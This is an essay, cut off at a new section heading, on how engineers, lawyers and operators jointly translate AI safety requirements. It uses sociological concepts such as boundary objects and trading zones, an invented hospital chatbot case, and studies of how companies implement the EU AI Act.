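# How engineers, lawyers and operators jointly decide what counts as safe AI

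## Three occupations, three meanings of "safe", and the concepts used to study them

Before an organisation puts an artificial intelligence (AI) system into use, people from several occupations usually share the decision that it is safe enough. Technical staff (engineers, data scientists and safety researchers) build, train and test the system. Legal staff (lawyers, compliance officers and policy staff) interpret the laws, contracts and company rules that apply to it. Operators run, supervise or use it, and may be nurses, safety drivers, investigators or soldiers. These groups pass safety requirements to one another. A safety requirement is a statement of what a system or its users must or must not do for deployment to be acceptable. It may start as a phrase in a statute and end as a number in a test script or a line in a shift handbook. At each step, somebody restates it in terms that another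 group can use.

Since the 1980s, sociologists have studied cooperation between groups that mean different things by the same word, mostly in settings unrelated to AI, including a zoological museum, a fishing bay and several physics laboratories. They disagree about how these groups manage to work together and when they fail.

### A meeting about a hospital chatbot

Suppose that a hospital wants to release a chatbot for patients who have just gone home after surgery. (The example and its figures are invented.) The engineer reports that her team put 2,000 test questions to the system and that clinicians judged 24 of the answers unsafe, a failure rate of 1.2%. The hospital's lawyer replies that the hospital has a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm people whom its conduct could foreseeably injure. He says it owes that duty to each patient, not just to the average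 one. He asks what happens if a woman tells the chatbot that her calf is swollen, which can be a sign of a blood clot, and it tells her to rest. The nurse who runs the telephone line is worried about staffing, because the chatbot passes 15% of its conversations to her team. At 400 conversations a day and six minutes a call, that makes 60 calls and six hours of unscheduled nursing time each day.

The engineer proposes that the chatbot hand over to a nurse whenever it is less than confident, which lowers the failure rate to 0.4%. If real patients ask questions like those in the test, that means one or two unsafe answers a day instead of about five. But the number of handovers doubles, and the nurses now need twelve hours to handle them. The system is three times as safe by the engineer's measure, but it may be more dangerous by the nurse's, because a patient with a clot now waits behind twice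 as many callers. The lawyer welcomes the lower failure rate but dislikes the longer queue, and notices that the hospital's knowledge of both is now recorded in the minutes.

All three are reasoning well by the standards of their own work. For the engineer, evidence is a measurement that someone else could repeat. She learns little from a single alarming conversation, since any such system will eventually produce one. She fears being misled by a measurement, for example because the test set looks nothing like what patients type, or because an update made some answers worse without changing the average. She answers to a manager with a release date and to colleagues who can rerun her tests.

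For the lawyer, one conversation can be the whole case. He looks to statutes, earlier judgments and records of what the hospital knew and did, and he fears a foreseeable harm that the hospital had on record but did not act on. The failure rate is awkward for him because it proves both that the hospital tested with care and that it expected some patients to get bad advice. He answers to the hospital's board and, through it, to regulators and courts.

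The nurse trusts the call log, the near misses and what she has seen on shift. She fears an urgent call that nobody picks up in time, or a colleague who has stopped reading alerts because most are trivial. She answers to the patient on the line, her manager and her licensing body.

Real people don't fit these categories neatly, and occupation only partly explains their differences. *Achieving Safety* (Lutters and Ackerman, 2002) describes an aircraft manufacturer's support office where two groups of engineers worked side by side on repairs to damaged planes. Lutters spent thirteen months there. The Structures group, 27 people, dealt with the airlines, and management tied their pay to speed, completeness and customer satisfaction. The Stress group ran the mathematical models that predict whether a repaired part will hold, and its analysts ruled each repair safe or not safe. The company deliberately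 kept them away from the airlines so that no customer could pressure them. Structures needed Stress for more than 80% of its jobs, and the two groups quarrelled over time. A Structures engineer would toss a file onto an analyst's desk and demand immediate attention, while a hard calculation could take days. The groups differed in background and vocabulary, but they were all engineers working on the same aircraft, and much of the friction came from whom each group had to satisfy.

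### Translation and boundary objects

The oldest of the concepts is translation, which means restating a problem or a requirement in another group's terms. The restatement can change who takes part and what they are required to do. The French sociologist Michel Callon developed the concept in the mid-1980s from a study of scallop fishing in St Brieuc Bay, in Brittany. Three marine researchers wanted to know whether scallop larvae there would anchor themselves to artificial collectors, as a related species did in Japan, so that the dwindling stock could recover. Callon divided their efforts into four moments. In problematisation, the researchers defined everyone's problem so that solving it required their own research programme. In interessement, they worked to hold the other parties to that definition and away from rival ones, using nets and collectors for the larvae and meetings for the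 fishermen. In enrolment, bargaining settled who would play which part. In mobilisation, a small number of anchored larvae came to represent all the scallops in the bay, and a few delegates came to represent all the fishermen. The arrangement later failed when the larvae stopped anchoring in useful numbers and fishermen fished the protected stock.

*Boundary Objects and their Use in Agile Systems Engineering* (Wohlrab, Pelliccione and colleagues, 2019), a study involving 53 practitioners from six automotive companies, explains that when a translation succeeds, one actor becomes the spokesman for the combined concerns of the rest. At the hospital, this would happen if the engineer persuaded everybody that the problem is the failure rate. The duty of care would become a threshold and the queue a setting to adjust, and anyone with a new worry would have to show its effect on the rate to be heard.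 On Callon's account, a mixed team should acquire a dominant version of "safe" that lasts only as long as the people it supposedly covers go along with it.

Star and Griesemer (1989), in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, thought that this model described joint work from only one participant's point of view. In most joint work, several groups try to translate one another's interests at once, and unless they use coercion, each has to leave those interests intact enough to keep the others as allies. Their case was the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at Berkeley between 1907 and 1939. Annie Alexander, who had inherited a shipping and sugar fortune, paid for the museum because she wanted a record of California's disappearing nature. Its director, Joseph Grinnell, wanted decades of precise data for a theory of how changing environments drive evolution. Amateur collectors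 wanted to take part in science and protect the places they loved. The university wanted prestige without paying for it, and the trappers wanted money.

These people never agreed on what the museum was for. Star and Griesemer attribute its success to two things. Grinnell standardised methods: he told collectors exactly how to label a specimen and note its habitat, and they could follow him without learning any evolutionary theory. The other factor was what the two authors named boundary objects, things that several groups use together while each reads them differently. Such an object is loose enough to fit each group's needs and firm enough for all of them to recognise it as the same thing. It has little structure in common use and a good deal more once one group takes it away to work on. They list four kinds, without claiming that the list is complete:

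- Repositories are indexed collections, such as a library or the museum itself, from which each group takes what it needs without discussing its purposes with the others.
- Ideal types are deliberately vague descriptions, like a diagram or the concept of a species, which match no single specimen and are useful for that reason.
- Coincident boundaries enclose different contents in the same outline. Collectors and biologists both used maps of California, but the collectors filled theirs with trails and campsites and the biologists with shaded "life zones".
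- Standardised forms collect the same details from scattered people, as the museum's form did from anyone who caught an animal.

A mixed team should be able to cooperate while each member keeps their own meaning of "safe". The hospital could keep one record for every chatbot conversation, with the question, the answer, the time and whether a nurse took over. The engineer would count the records, the lawyer would keep them as proof of diligence, and the nurse would use them to ring people back. Industry has taken up the idea in roughly this form. Wohlrab and colleagues advise car makers to separate the documents that several teams share from those that only one team uses, and to create the shared ones early while letting teams handle the rest as they like. They point out that some requirements, such as performance, cut across components, so no single team can own them. Safety at the hospital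 is one of these requirements because it depends on the model, the rota and the lawyer's advice.

The museum is a favourable case for the concept, however. Star and Griesemer acknowledge that the surviving archives favour the director and the patron over collectors and trappers, and they name other ways of settling differences, including coercion and silencing. In a chapter available in German as *Kategoriale Arbeit und Grenzinfrastrukturen*, Bowker and Star write that the concept suits cooperative and fairly equal situations, and that imposed standards and deception work differently. Even at Berkeley, shared objects were not always enough. Alexander complained that trappers could hardly be persuaded to kill an animal without breaking its skull, which spoiled the specimen. When men cared nothing for science, the museum paid them.

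### When the shared document is itself in dispute

The term "boundary object" spread quickly and lost precision. In *This is Not a Boundary Object* (2010), Star complained that most people who used it had kept only one of its three parts, interpretive flexibility, which means that different groups read the same thing in different ways. That is true of almost anything, and audiences kept asking her whether everything was a boundary object. The other two parts are the working arrangements and information needs that give the object its structure, and the movement back and forth between a vague shared version and precise local ones. By this standard, a policy document that three departments interpret differently is a boundary object only if at least one of them turns it into something exact for its own work while keeping the common version recognisable to the others.

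One of Star's examples shows that something can coordinate people very well without being accurate, which should worry anyone who relies on a shared number. The nineteenth-century physiologist David Ferrier had mapped functions onto the brains of monkeys. Having no human subjects, he copied the marked areas onto a drawing of a human brain. The map was wrong in detail, but it was a great success because clinicians and laboratory scientists could both point to it when they talked.

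Lee (2007), in *Boundary Negotiating Artifacts*, went further and argued that many supposed boundary objects are not boundary objects at all. She spent more than 200 hours with a museum team designing a travelling exhibition about dogs. The scientific curators wrote a long narrative and took it to be the plan. The educators, who believed that visitors give each display about half a minute, treated the narrative as raw material and wrote a shorter one. One curator was stunned to find whole concepts altered or gone. An exhibit designer drew concept maps, partly to bring the curators back into decisions about structure. The team used the educators' version, first as an outline and then as the text of the labels, though the curators opposed it until the project ended.

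Lee calls such things boundary negotiating artifacts, which are documents or tools that groups use to argue about a meaning that is not yet settled. She distinguishes five types. Self-explanation artifacts are private notes and sketches. Inclusion artifacts propose a new idea to the group. The designer used one, a drawing of a small theatre, to win over the curators against educators who dreaded the extra work. Compilation artifacts align two groups just long enough to pass on information, as when a designer and an educator drew up a table for the graphic artists and then had to explain how to read it. Structuring artifacts, such as the rival narratives, set an order for everyone's work. Borrowed artifacts are ones that another group uses in a way their makers did not foresee. For example, a fabricator who could not get a clear answer about what to build cut up the others' documents and pasted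 together his own.

When asked whether the people in her study had simply behaved badly, Lee answered that they were perfectly nice people acting rationally on a complex project with no routine to follow. She suggests that boundary objects belong mainly to routine or simple work, while negotiating artifacts are common in new and complicated work and may be an early stage of boundary objects. One exhibition is not enough evidence to establish this, but a hospital with its first chatbot has more in common with her dog exhibition than with the work done using Grinnell's collecting forms. If she is right, the engineer, the lawyer and the nurse can each be expected to bring their own document (a test report, a risk memorandum, a staffing plan), and the important question is which document the others end up having to edit.

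### Trading zones and interactional expertise

The concept of a trading zone comes from Peter Galison, a historian of physics, who asked how theorists, experimenters and instrument builders worked together when they used the same words differently. He drew on the example of trade between peoples with no common language. In a trading zone, groups with different languages work together without agreeing on the meaning of everything they exchange. They develop a pidgin, a reduced language sufficient for the task, and sometimes a creole, a full language that newcomers can grow up in. Collins, Evans and Gorman (2017), in *Trading zones revisited*, give biochemistry as the standard example of a field that grew out of such an in-between language.

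They also think Galison described only one kind of trading zone. They classify trading zones by how far the groups' cultures merge and how much coercion holds the cooperation together. Biochemistry is an example of cultures merging voluntarily. When cultures merge under pressure, one group's way of speaking displaces the other's. When groups stay separate and cooperate willingly, they share only part of their cultures. The shared part may be a boundary object or interactional expertise, which is the ability to talk competently in a field's language without being able to do its work. When groups stay separate and are forced to cooperate, the extreme case is the galley slave, who can row without knowing that he is on a ship.

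A paid contractor who delivers exactly what a specification lists is in the same position with respect to understanding, though not in other respects. Collins and colleagues hired a software firm to build a program for their experiments and assumed the firm would adapt as it came to understand their needs. Instead, it built what the specification said and charged extra for every departure. They eventually hired a programmer who became part of the research team. They advise bringing expertise into the team, rather than buying it from outside, whenever nobody can fully specify the task at the start.

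They describe two ways of absorbing it. In the first, an ambassador spends long enough with another group to learn how its members think, then returns able to say how they would react. Gravitational-wave physicists did this with astronomers, whose telescopes they needed to point at the right patch of sky. In the second, someone trained in the other field joins the group and brings the knowledge along. Both are forms of bridging work, which carries concerns and explanations between departments.

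At the hospital, a lawyer who asks the engineer for "a failure rate below 1%" has specified a deliverable. The engineer can meet that target without learning why the lawyer wanted it, and meeting it will protect patients only to the extent that the lawyer knew beforehand what to ask for. An engineer who had spent two weeks beside the telephone nurses might have asked how long callers wait. The prediction is that a mixed team depends on having at least one member who can speak for an absent group, and that it runs into trouble when it treats an open-ended question as a request for a deliverable. The evidence is a handful of cases from physics and from the authors' own research, so it is better support for the mechanism than for any estimate of how often the trouble occurs.

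### Differences of vocabulary, meaning and interest

Paul Carlile, a management scholar who studied product development in the car industry, argued in *Transferring, Translating, and Transforming* (2004) that problems between groups only sometimes come from a lack of understanding, the cause that objects and languages both suggest. He distinguished three kinds of boundary between groups.

At a syntactic boundary, the groups lack a common vocabulary. Once they share one, they can simply transfer knowledge. If the hospital's engineers log "events" and its nurses log "incidents", a common list of codes solves the problem. At a semantic boundary, the groups use the same words with different meanings. The engineer may count a correct answer that arrives after an hour as a success, while the nurse counts it as a failure. They have to explain what they mean until the difference is clear, which Carlile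 calls translating, in a narrower sense than Callon's. At a pragmatic boundary, the groups understand each other but have conflicting interests, because what is good for one creates problems for the other. The extra six hours of nursing time are a difference of this sort. Someone must pay for more nurses, accept the higher failure rate, narrow the chatbot's job or postpone the release, and each choice requires somebody to give up something they have worked for. Carlile calls this transforming, because people have to negotiate and change what they know and do. He expected such conflicts to become more common as the work became more novel.

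The accounts lead to different responses when the hospital team is at odds. Someone who follows Star and Griesemer will look for a better shared record and will not mind that the three never agree on a definition. Someone who follows Carlile will ask who bears the burden and will expect a better form to leave the disagreement unresolved. Collins and colleagues would send the engineer to the telephone line, which helps with a semantic difference but may sharpen a pragmatic one, because she would come back knowing how much her fix requires of the nurses. Callon's account is the least comfortable because it allows for a settlement in which the nurse agrees to a definition that works against her.

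The aircraft support office partly supports both theories. Structures and Stress shared a database that summarised earlier requests, analyses, answers and regulatory approvals, which helped them complete some 12,000 jobs in 1999 without a common view of what mattered most. This fits the museum model. But the shared records did not end the conflict over speed. After one especially bad month the managers of both groups left, and the company began to redesign how the groups worked together. Lutters and Ackerman also found that engineers kept reinterpreting the records in the light of the negotiations behind them. The company wanted some of this conflict, a point that neither theory stresses. To give the analysts no reason to hurry, it kept them away from customers, and a settlement that gave both groups the same interests would have removed this safeguard.

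### Kept, changed or lost

When one group restates a safety requirement for another, its meaning may be kept, changed or lost. The wording is a poor guide to which has happened, because either the wording or the meaning can change without the other. It is more reliable to check which cases one version rules out and the other allows, and who must now deal with those cases.

Suppose the requirement is that a patient who reports a warning sign must reach a nurse in time. A new version keeps that meaning if it rules out the same cases for the same reason. The engineer might write a test from a list of warning signs that the nurses drew up. The test would pass only if a nurse picks up within a set number of minutes. The wording is almost entirely different, but a deployment that would have breached the old requirement still breaches the new one.

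A new version of a requirement changes its meaning if it still constrains the decision but stops different cases or puts the burden on different people. "Fewer than 1% of answers may be unsafe" is a real constraint because a team could fail it. But it averages over patients, ignores waiting time and turns a duty of the hospital into a property of the software. Such a change is not necessarily for the worse. It may replace a vague duty that nobody could check with a narrower one that somebody does check, and people can reasonably disagree about whether that is a good exchange.

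A requirement loses its meaning when its purpose no longer affects any decision. Sometimes this happens because the next form has no place for the original concern. In the archives on Ferrier's circle, Star found printed sheets on which poor families recorded the seizures of epileptic relatives. The families had written what they thought important in the margins, such as soup that was too hot or a ride alone in a carriage, but the doctors filed the sheets and ignored the notes. A nurse's remark about the queue can be lost in the same way if the release form has a field only for a failure rate. In other cases the words remain but don't affect any decision, as when the chatbot ends every answer with advice to seek help if worried and the hospital counts this as meeting its duty. Sociologists of law call the organised form of this "symbolic compliance", meaning policies, forms and audits that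 signal obedience to a law without securing its purpose.

Engineers, lawyers and operators may judge the same restatement of a requirement differently. The engineer can sincerely believe that the 1% threshold keeps the meaning of the duty of care, while the nurse sees that it has dropped the only part she was worried about. To settle this, they have to return to the requirement's purpose and to particular cases, starting with the woman with the swollen calf and how long she waited.

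## From legal text to engineering task: the EU AI Act inside companies

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (the AI Act), which entered into force in August 2024, regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. It bans some uses, requires openness about others (people talking to a chatbot must be able to tell that it is a machine), and leaves most systems alone. Its strictest requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, scores borrowers or sets priorities for ambulances. Under Articles 9 to 15, the company that provides such a system must manage its risks, govern its data, document it, build in logging, give instructions to the organisations that use it, make human oversight possible, and ensure that the system is suitably accurate, robust and secure against cyberattacks.

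Legislators wrote these duties in general terms, without numbers, so that one text could cover both software that scores credit and software that dispatches ambulances. Before an engineer can act on a duty, somebody has to decide what it means for a particular piece of software.

### From statute to standard to software task

*Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi et al., 2026) describes three levels at which people specify the Act's requirements. Legislators set binding duties in general terms. The European Commission and the standards bodies then work out what those duties imply for particular technologies, and engineers turn the result into software requirements and tests. For example, Article 15 requires a system to be robust. A standard might list the kinds of disturbance that a traffic camera system has to withstand, and an engineer might then write a script that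 blurs the images and checks that the error rate stays below 2%.

Harmonised standards, the middle level, are technical specifications that European standards bodies draft at the Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal publishes a reference to a standard, a system that conforms to it is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. A company may choose another route, but it must then make its own case that its solution meets the requirement.

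Without a standard, engineers and lawyers both work directly from the statute, and they read it differently. Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2026) observe in *MARLA* that an engineer assessing robustness will look for a benchmark and a threshold, while a lawyer reading Article 15 will think about obligations and the state of the art. Neither can easily check whether the other's answer is adequate.

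Interpreting a single word or phrase can also involve a choice. *Beyond silos* (Siclari, Lannier and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team of legal scholars and software engineers tried to turn the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, into rules for checking banking apps. Companies must answer people's requests about their data "without undue delay". Legislators deliberately left the length of that delay open, but a program needs a specific duration. The team found that its lawyers and engineers even disagreed about what made a requirement "incomplete". The engineers meant that a value was missing, such as the number of days. The lawyers also needed to know where the software would run, because national laws can change what the GDPR requires. Belgium's law on money laundering, for example, removes some data rights that the GDPR otherwise grants. A developer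 who enters "30 days" has therefore completed the requirement in the engineers' sense, but the resulting rule may not fit the law of the country where the app is used.

In many cases the provider makes these choices alone. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues give the example of a small firm with high-risk recruitment software. The firm can assess its own compliance through internal checks, so it translates the law into tests and then judges whether its system passes them. Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 experts on AI regulation for *Two Means to an End Goal* and found three main problems of translation, one of which was who should be responsible for interpreting the rules.

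### What applies in December 2026

None of the duties in Articles 9 to 15 binds a company yet. They were due to start applying in August 2026, but the EU postponed them by amending the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation in force since 27 July 2026. The duties for high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment and credit scoring, now start on 2 December 2027, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The duties for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws start on 2 August 2028.

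Other parts of the Act do apply. The original bans took effect in February 2025, the rules for general-purpose models in August 2025, and most of the remaining provisions on 2 August 2026. New bans added by the Omnibus took effect on 2 December 2026, along with a duty to mark AI-generated content for certain systems already on the market before August. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, a commentary from a European research project, says the Omnibus restricts uses including sexual deepfakes made without consent and AI-generated child abuse material, and simplifies some obligations for smaller organisations.

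Missing standards were one of the official reasons for the postponement. In May 2023 the Commission had asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards on high-risk systems. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first harmonised standard in October 2026, and it covers quality management, meaning how a provider organises its work. The others, on subjects such as risk management, data quality, logging, human oversight and robustness, are still in development. The Commission has not requested standards for general-purpose models. It points companies to a code of practice, which doesn't bring the presumption of compliance that harmonised standards do.

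So a company preparing a high-risk product has another year but little more guidance. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that Brussels has only gained time. Her main objection is that the Act requires too much of high-risk systems, and clearer standards would not resolve that. For many companies, the more immediate problem is that they can't tell how much the Act requires.

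### Representative of whom?

Article 10 requires the data used to train, validate and test a high-risk system to be "sufficiently representative". *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) identifies four possible readings for hiring software. The data could represent the general population, the labour force in the occupation, the people who apply, or the qualified applicants.

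Suppose a company builds software to rank applicants for warehouse supervisor jobs. (All figures here are invented.) The training data consist of 1,000 past applications, 200 of them from women. The Act sets no tolerance, so the company allows women's share of the data to be at most 5 percentage points below their share of the reference group. Women make up half of the general population and 30% of warehouse supervisors. Among the applicants, 140 women and 360 men hold the required safety certificate, so women make up 28% of the qualified applicants.

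| Reading of "representative" | Women in the reference group | Women in the data | Shortfall | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General population | 50% | 20% | 30 points | Fails |
| Labour force in the occupation | 30% | 20% | 10 points | Fails |
| Actual applicants | 20% | 20% | 0 points | Passes |
| Qualified applicants | 28% | 20% | 8 points | Fails |

The same file passes under one of the four readings if the company sets the tolerance at 5 points, and under three if it sets it at 10. The engineering task also depends on the reading. To match the general population while keeping all the men's records, the team would need 600 more applications from women, many of whom would never have sought such a job. To match the qualified applicants, it would need about 110, and to match the actual applicants, it would need none.

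A lawyer should be suspicious of how easily data can satisfy that last reading. The data are the applications, so they will nearly always resemble the applicants. If women don't apply because of how the employer advertises, the data will reproduce their absence and still pass. Sharma and Molamohammadi warn that data from an applicant pool may carry past discrimination forward. But they don't recommend the general population as the safe choice, because such a dataset may contain too few people who are qualified for a specialised job.

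The rest of Article 10 helps a little by tying data quality to the system's intended purpose and the people it will be used on, which favours some version of "applicants" over the whole population. But a software company sells to many employers. One customer's applicants may be 20% women and another's 45%, and a system trained on the first employer's records may treat the second's applicants badly. A lawyer could defend several of these readings in good faith, but an engineer has to pick one before writing the test. If nobody records the choice, the test report will show that the system passed but not which reading the engineer used.

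The applicant reading, as this company uses it, rules out almost no dataset the company would have chosen. The clause is still in the compliance file, marked as passed, but it no longer affects any decision.

### Fourteen requirements, eight developers and ninety minutes

*Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026) describes from the inside how one company made such choices, which outsiders rarely see. Jarvers worked as AI governance officer at a start-up that makes software for training and guiding industrial workers, and he studied his own attempt to bring the AI Act to its developers. About ten people worked in development and related roles. The company already held certificates for information security and AI management, but these showed only that the organisation had suitable processes. The Act sets requirements for each system, such as what it must log, and the developers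 knew little about these requirements.

Drawing on earlier consultations with legal scholars, Jarvers first reduced Articles 9 to 15 of the EU AI Act, two further articles and an annex to 14 requirements in six groups: technical documentation, data governance, risk management, transparency, performance evaluation, and human oversight and monitoring. He left out duties that mainly concerned company leaders or outside assessors. He and the chief technology officer then adapted the list to the company's products in two meetings. Much of the interpretation was therefore done before any developer saw the requirements.

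The workshop took place in November 2025 and lasted 90 minutes, the most that management would pay for. Three AI engineers, four other software developers and a product owner took part. They split into three groups, and each group took two of the six subjects, wrote down what the company already did and proposed ways to meet each requirement. Everyone then debated where to place the proposals on a chart of impact against effort until they agreed. Afterwards the researchers and the chief technology officer turned the proposals into a twelve-month plan, with tasks in the ticketing system that developers already used for their other work.

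Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos found three patterns in how the developers related to the requirements. Some requirements overlapped with the team's own plans, which the study calls convergence. Others described what the team already did. For example, the Act requires people to know when they are dealing with an AI system, and the company's chatbot already had a telling name, a familiar icon and an introductory message. The team dealt with this requirement in an audit of about two hours, most of it spent writing this down. In the third pattern, disconnection, developers saw technical documentation, formal risk management and data governance as extra work with no clear benefit for the product.

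Legal and engineering aims converged most clearly on logging. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically so that people can identify risks and monitor the system after its release. The developers already wanted better records because customers described errors badly. Two of them installed Langfuse, an open-source tool that records a language model's inputs and outputs. The job took about 32 person-hours. They hit a technical problem on the first day, and the chief technology officer allowed only one more day because a delivery to a customer was due. An engineer said the team could now trace exactly what had happened when a customer reported a fault.

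Technical documentation fared worse, although the first step took only about eight hours. Jarvers interviewed three developers and drew diagrams of the system's architecture with them. The developers called the documentation's value beyond compliance "negligible" and worried about keeping it up to date. The Act promises small companies a simplified form, but the Commission had still not released it twenty months after the Act became law, so the team might have to rewrite its documentation in another format.

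During the workshop, the developers asked who benefits from a requirement. That question explains the difference better than the hours these first steps took, since logging took four times as long as the diagrams. The developers gave high impact to whatever helped users or themselves and low impact to whatever mainly helped auditors and regulators. They placed formal risk management in the "Money Pit" corner of the chart. They already looked for risks every day when they tested and reviewed code, but they objected to the formal, auditable version of that work. Data governance was difficult for a different reason. The team used other companies' models and trained none of its own, so it struggled to work out which parts of Article 10 required anything of it.

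The developers welcomed the logging requirement but implemented only part of it. For certain high-risk systems, Article 12 also requires records of which person checked a result, whereas the new logs identify only the customer organisation. Recording individuals would have meant rebuilding parts of the login and logging systems, and might have conflicted with privacy. The developers built the part that helped them find bugs and left out the part that would help an investigator find the responsible person. This broke no rule, because the company's products were not high-risk. But it suggests that developers can narrow a requirement even when they welcome it, and that this is harder to notice than neglect.

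The study's evidence is thin, as its authors mostly acknowledge. It covers eight weeks at one certified, well-disposed firm whose products fell outside the high-risk rules, so nobody there faced a fine or a blocked sale. Jarvers had designed the workshop, and the participants answered his surveys under their own names. An outside facilitator took separate notes and Papakyriakopoulos had no link to the company, which reduces the risk of bias but doesn't remove it. One developer wrote afterwards that governance now seemed "less like a necessary evil", but this may well have been politeness towards the governance officer, who was a colleague. The less flattering findings deserve more trust. Seven of the eight participants still agreed after the workshop that governance competed with product quality for time, and one complained that the requirements "could mean everything and nothing".

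No auditor, customer or practising lawyer took part either, so the impact chart shows how useful the requirements looked to the developers who would do the work. They saw least value in technical documentation. An assessor would have ranked the requirements differently. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) reports that people who assess AI systems for compliance have called technical documentation the most important factor in their judgement.

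### How far legal experts agree

Marino and colleagues' study gives some idea of what would happen if a developer who found the law vague asked a lawyer. They wanted to test whether language models can judge compliance with the AI Act, so they needed expert judgements for comparison. Because real technical documentation is mostly confidential, they had a language model write 120 excerpts about fictional high-risk systems, each addressing one of Articles 9, 10, 12, 14 and 15. They steered a third of the excerpts towards compliance and the rest towards a violation.

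Six people with legal training rated them: two qualified lawyers, three law graduates and a law student. Three of the six read each excerpt and scored it from 1, a very low probability of compliance, to 5, a very high one. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement among raters with the disagreement that chance alone would produce:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

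A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The result was 0.651, so the experts disagreed about 35% as much as they would have if they had scored at random. Marino and colleagues call this agreement moderate and too low for strong conclusions.

Two raters account for much of the gap. One tended to score almost a full point low and the other more than half a point high. Without them, alpha rises to 0.786, but the researchers kept all six raters in their analysis to avoid picking raters after seeing the results. Some of the disagreement was probably about how strict to be rather than what the documents described. That doesn't help a company much, because it can't choose a regulator of average strictness.

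On average, the experts disagreed most about Article 10, which contains the "sufficiently representative" clause, and Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Their widest split on a single excerpt was over the risk management of a credit-scoring system. Two experts thought compliance very probable and gave it a 5, while the third gave it a 1.

The experts differed less on an Article 10 excerpt about a system that predicts road hazards from data gathered mostly in wealthy city centres. Poorer and suburban districts had about 35% of the roads but supplied less than 12% of the incident reports, and the system's risk scores for incidents there were 17% too low on average. The fictional company had measured all this, tried to correct it without fully succeeding, and put a warning in the user documentation. Two experts rated the probability of compliance 3 ("moderate") and one rated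 it 2 ("low"). They all noticed the same flaw, but a company can't tell from either score whether it may sell the product. The expert who gave the 2 explained that Article 10 has few bright lines, so it was unclear how bad a system must be to earn a 1.

These figures may overstate or understate how much legal experts agree in practice. The raters spent around 20 minutes on each excerpt and could not question the engineers, whereas real assessments often involve long conversations between legal staff, technical staff and regulators, which could bring views closer together. But many excerpts contained a planted violation, and defects in real files may be harder to spot. The judgements date from September 2025, before any harmonised standard or court ruling. The best of the study's language models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, came within one point of the middle expert score on all but seven of the 120 excerpts.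 A model that reproduces the middle score of a divided panel can make assessments cheaper and more consistent, but it can't establish the missing threshold between a pass and a fail.

### Whether uncertainty is useful

Deckenbrunnen and colleagues argue that some of this uncertainty is useful. They write that nobody can remove it in advance because technology changes faster than rules. "Within reasonable bounds" it is also necessary, since it leaves room for engineers, lawyers and regulators to negotiate what a requirement should mean in practice. They use Lee's idea of boundary negotiating artifacts to describe this work. In their account, companies try out interpretations, authorities and standards bodies collect the results, and the Commission improves the rules. A standard fixed too early would end this process early. It might also lock in the preferences of the firms that can afford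 to sit on standards committees, and those firms may favour what is feasible and marketable over stronger protection of people's rights.

They qualify their argument by saying that the uncertainty should be temporary, that it does not excuse deliberately vague requirements, and that the long-term aim is still legal certainty. Their paper is conceptual, so evidence for and against the argument has to come from elsewhere.

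Buscemi and colleagues describe a trial at a Luxembourg bank that provides some of the better evidence for flexibility. They wanted to test the bank's customer chatbot for bias, but no law or standard specified which groups of people to compare. They began with seven categories, such as country of origin, and expanded the list to eleven with the bank's staff. The customer service team then drafted more than a hundred test cases in English, French and German. Thousands of runs found no open discrimination, but the chatbot's safety filter blocked some requests that mentioned one community while allowing equivalent requests about another. People who talk to customers every day had helped turn a legal idea into a better test. Still, they could have done the same under a standard that set seven categories as a minimum and invited additions. The case shows the value of flexibility, but that flexibility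 is compatible with much more certainty than companies have now. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues themselves favour a common core that can be adapted.

The costs are easier to see in a small company. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues cite surveys in which firms put off investment and prepare unevenly because they don't know what the rules require. Marino and colleagues collect estimates that one compliance assessment can take two and a half days, cost €7,500 and account for up to 17% of the expense of an AI project. Those estimates date from 2021, three years before the Act was final, and they leave out the cost of guessing wrong about the rules. In a trial of a regulatory sandbox, a programme in which companies test systems under an authority's supervision, Buscemi and colleagues found that an Italian start-up had to pay the whole cost of running its model through the tests, which limited how much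 testing could be done. They worry that evidence from such programmes will be skewed towards what richer participants can afford. If so, the rules that regulators eventually write will reflect those firms' experience, and uncertainty will have produced the bias that Deckenbrunnen and colleagues hoped to avoid by delaying the standards.

Companies face two kinds of uncertainty. Whether "representative" should refer to applicants or to the labour force depends on the job, the employer and the history of both, and people who know these things can reach a better answer than a committee could write in advance. The start-up's developers, who were waiting for a simplified documentation form, faced the second kind. They had nothing to negotiate and nobody to negotiate with, and they learned only to postpone the work. Any benefit from the first kind also depends on people sharing what they learned.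 Deckenbrunnen and colleagues concede that when a company assesses itself, most of the learning stays inside. The next firm then has to interpret the same clause again, and may reach the opposite conclusion.

The Omnibus has made the timing awkward for their argument. The sandboxes are meant to be the main place where companies and authorities work out such meanings together, but the Omnibus gave member states until 2 August 2027 to set one up. The high-risk duties for recruitment software begin on 2 December that year. If a country uses all the time allowed, a company that wants to agree with the authority on which applicants its data should represent will have four months to get an answer, collect the data and retrain the system.

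## From a legal phrase to a number: "unreasonable risk" in driverless cars

American vehicle law also has an open-ended safety clause. The definition of "motor vehicle safety" in govinfo's *Title 49—Transportation*, the official text of the federal statute, goes back to a 1966 act. Under this definition, a safe vehicle protects the public against "unreasonable risk" of accidents arising from its design, construction or performance, and against unreasonable risk of death or injury if an accident happens. Congress attached no number to the phrase. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, now uses nearly the same words to describe what it must establish before it releases new driving software.

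### Who decides what is unreasonable

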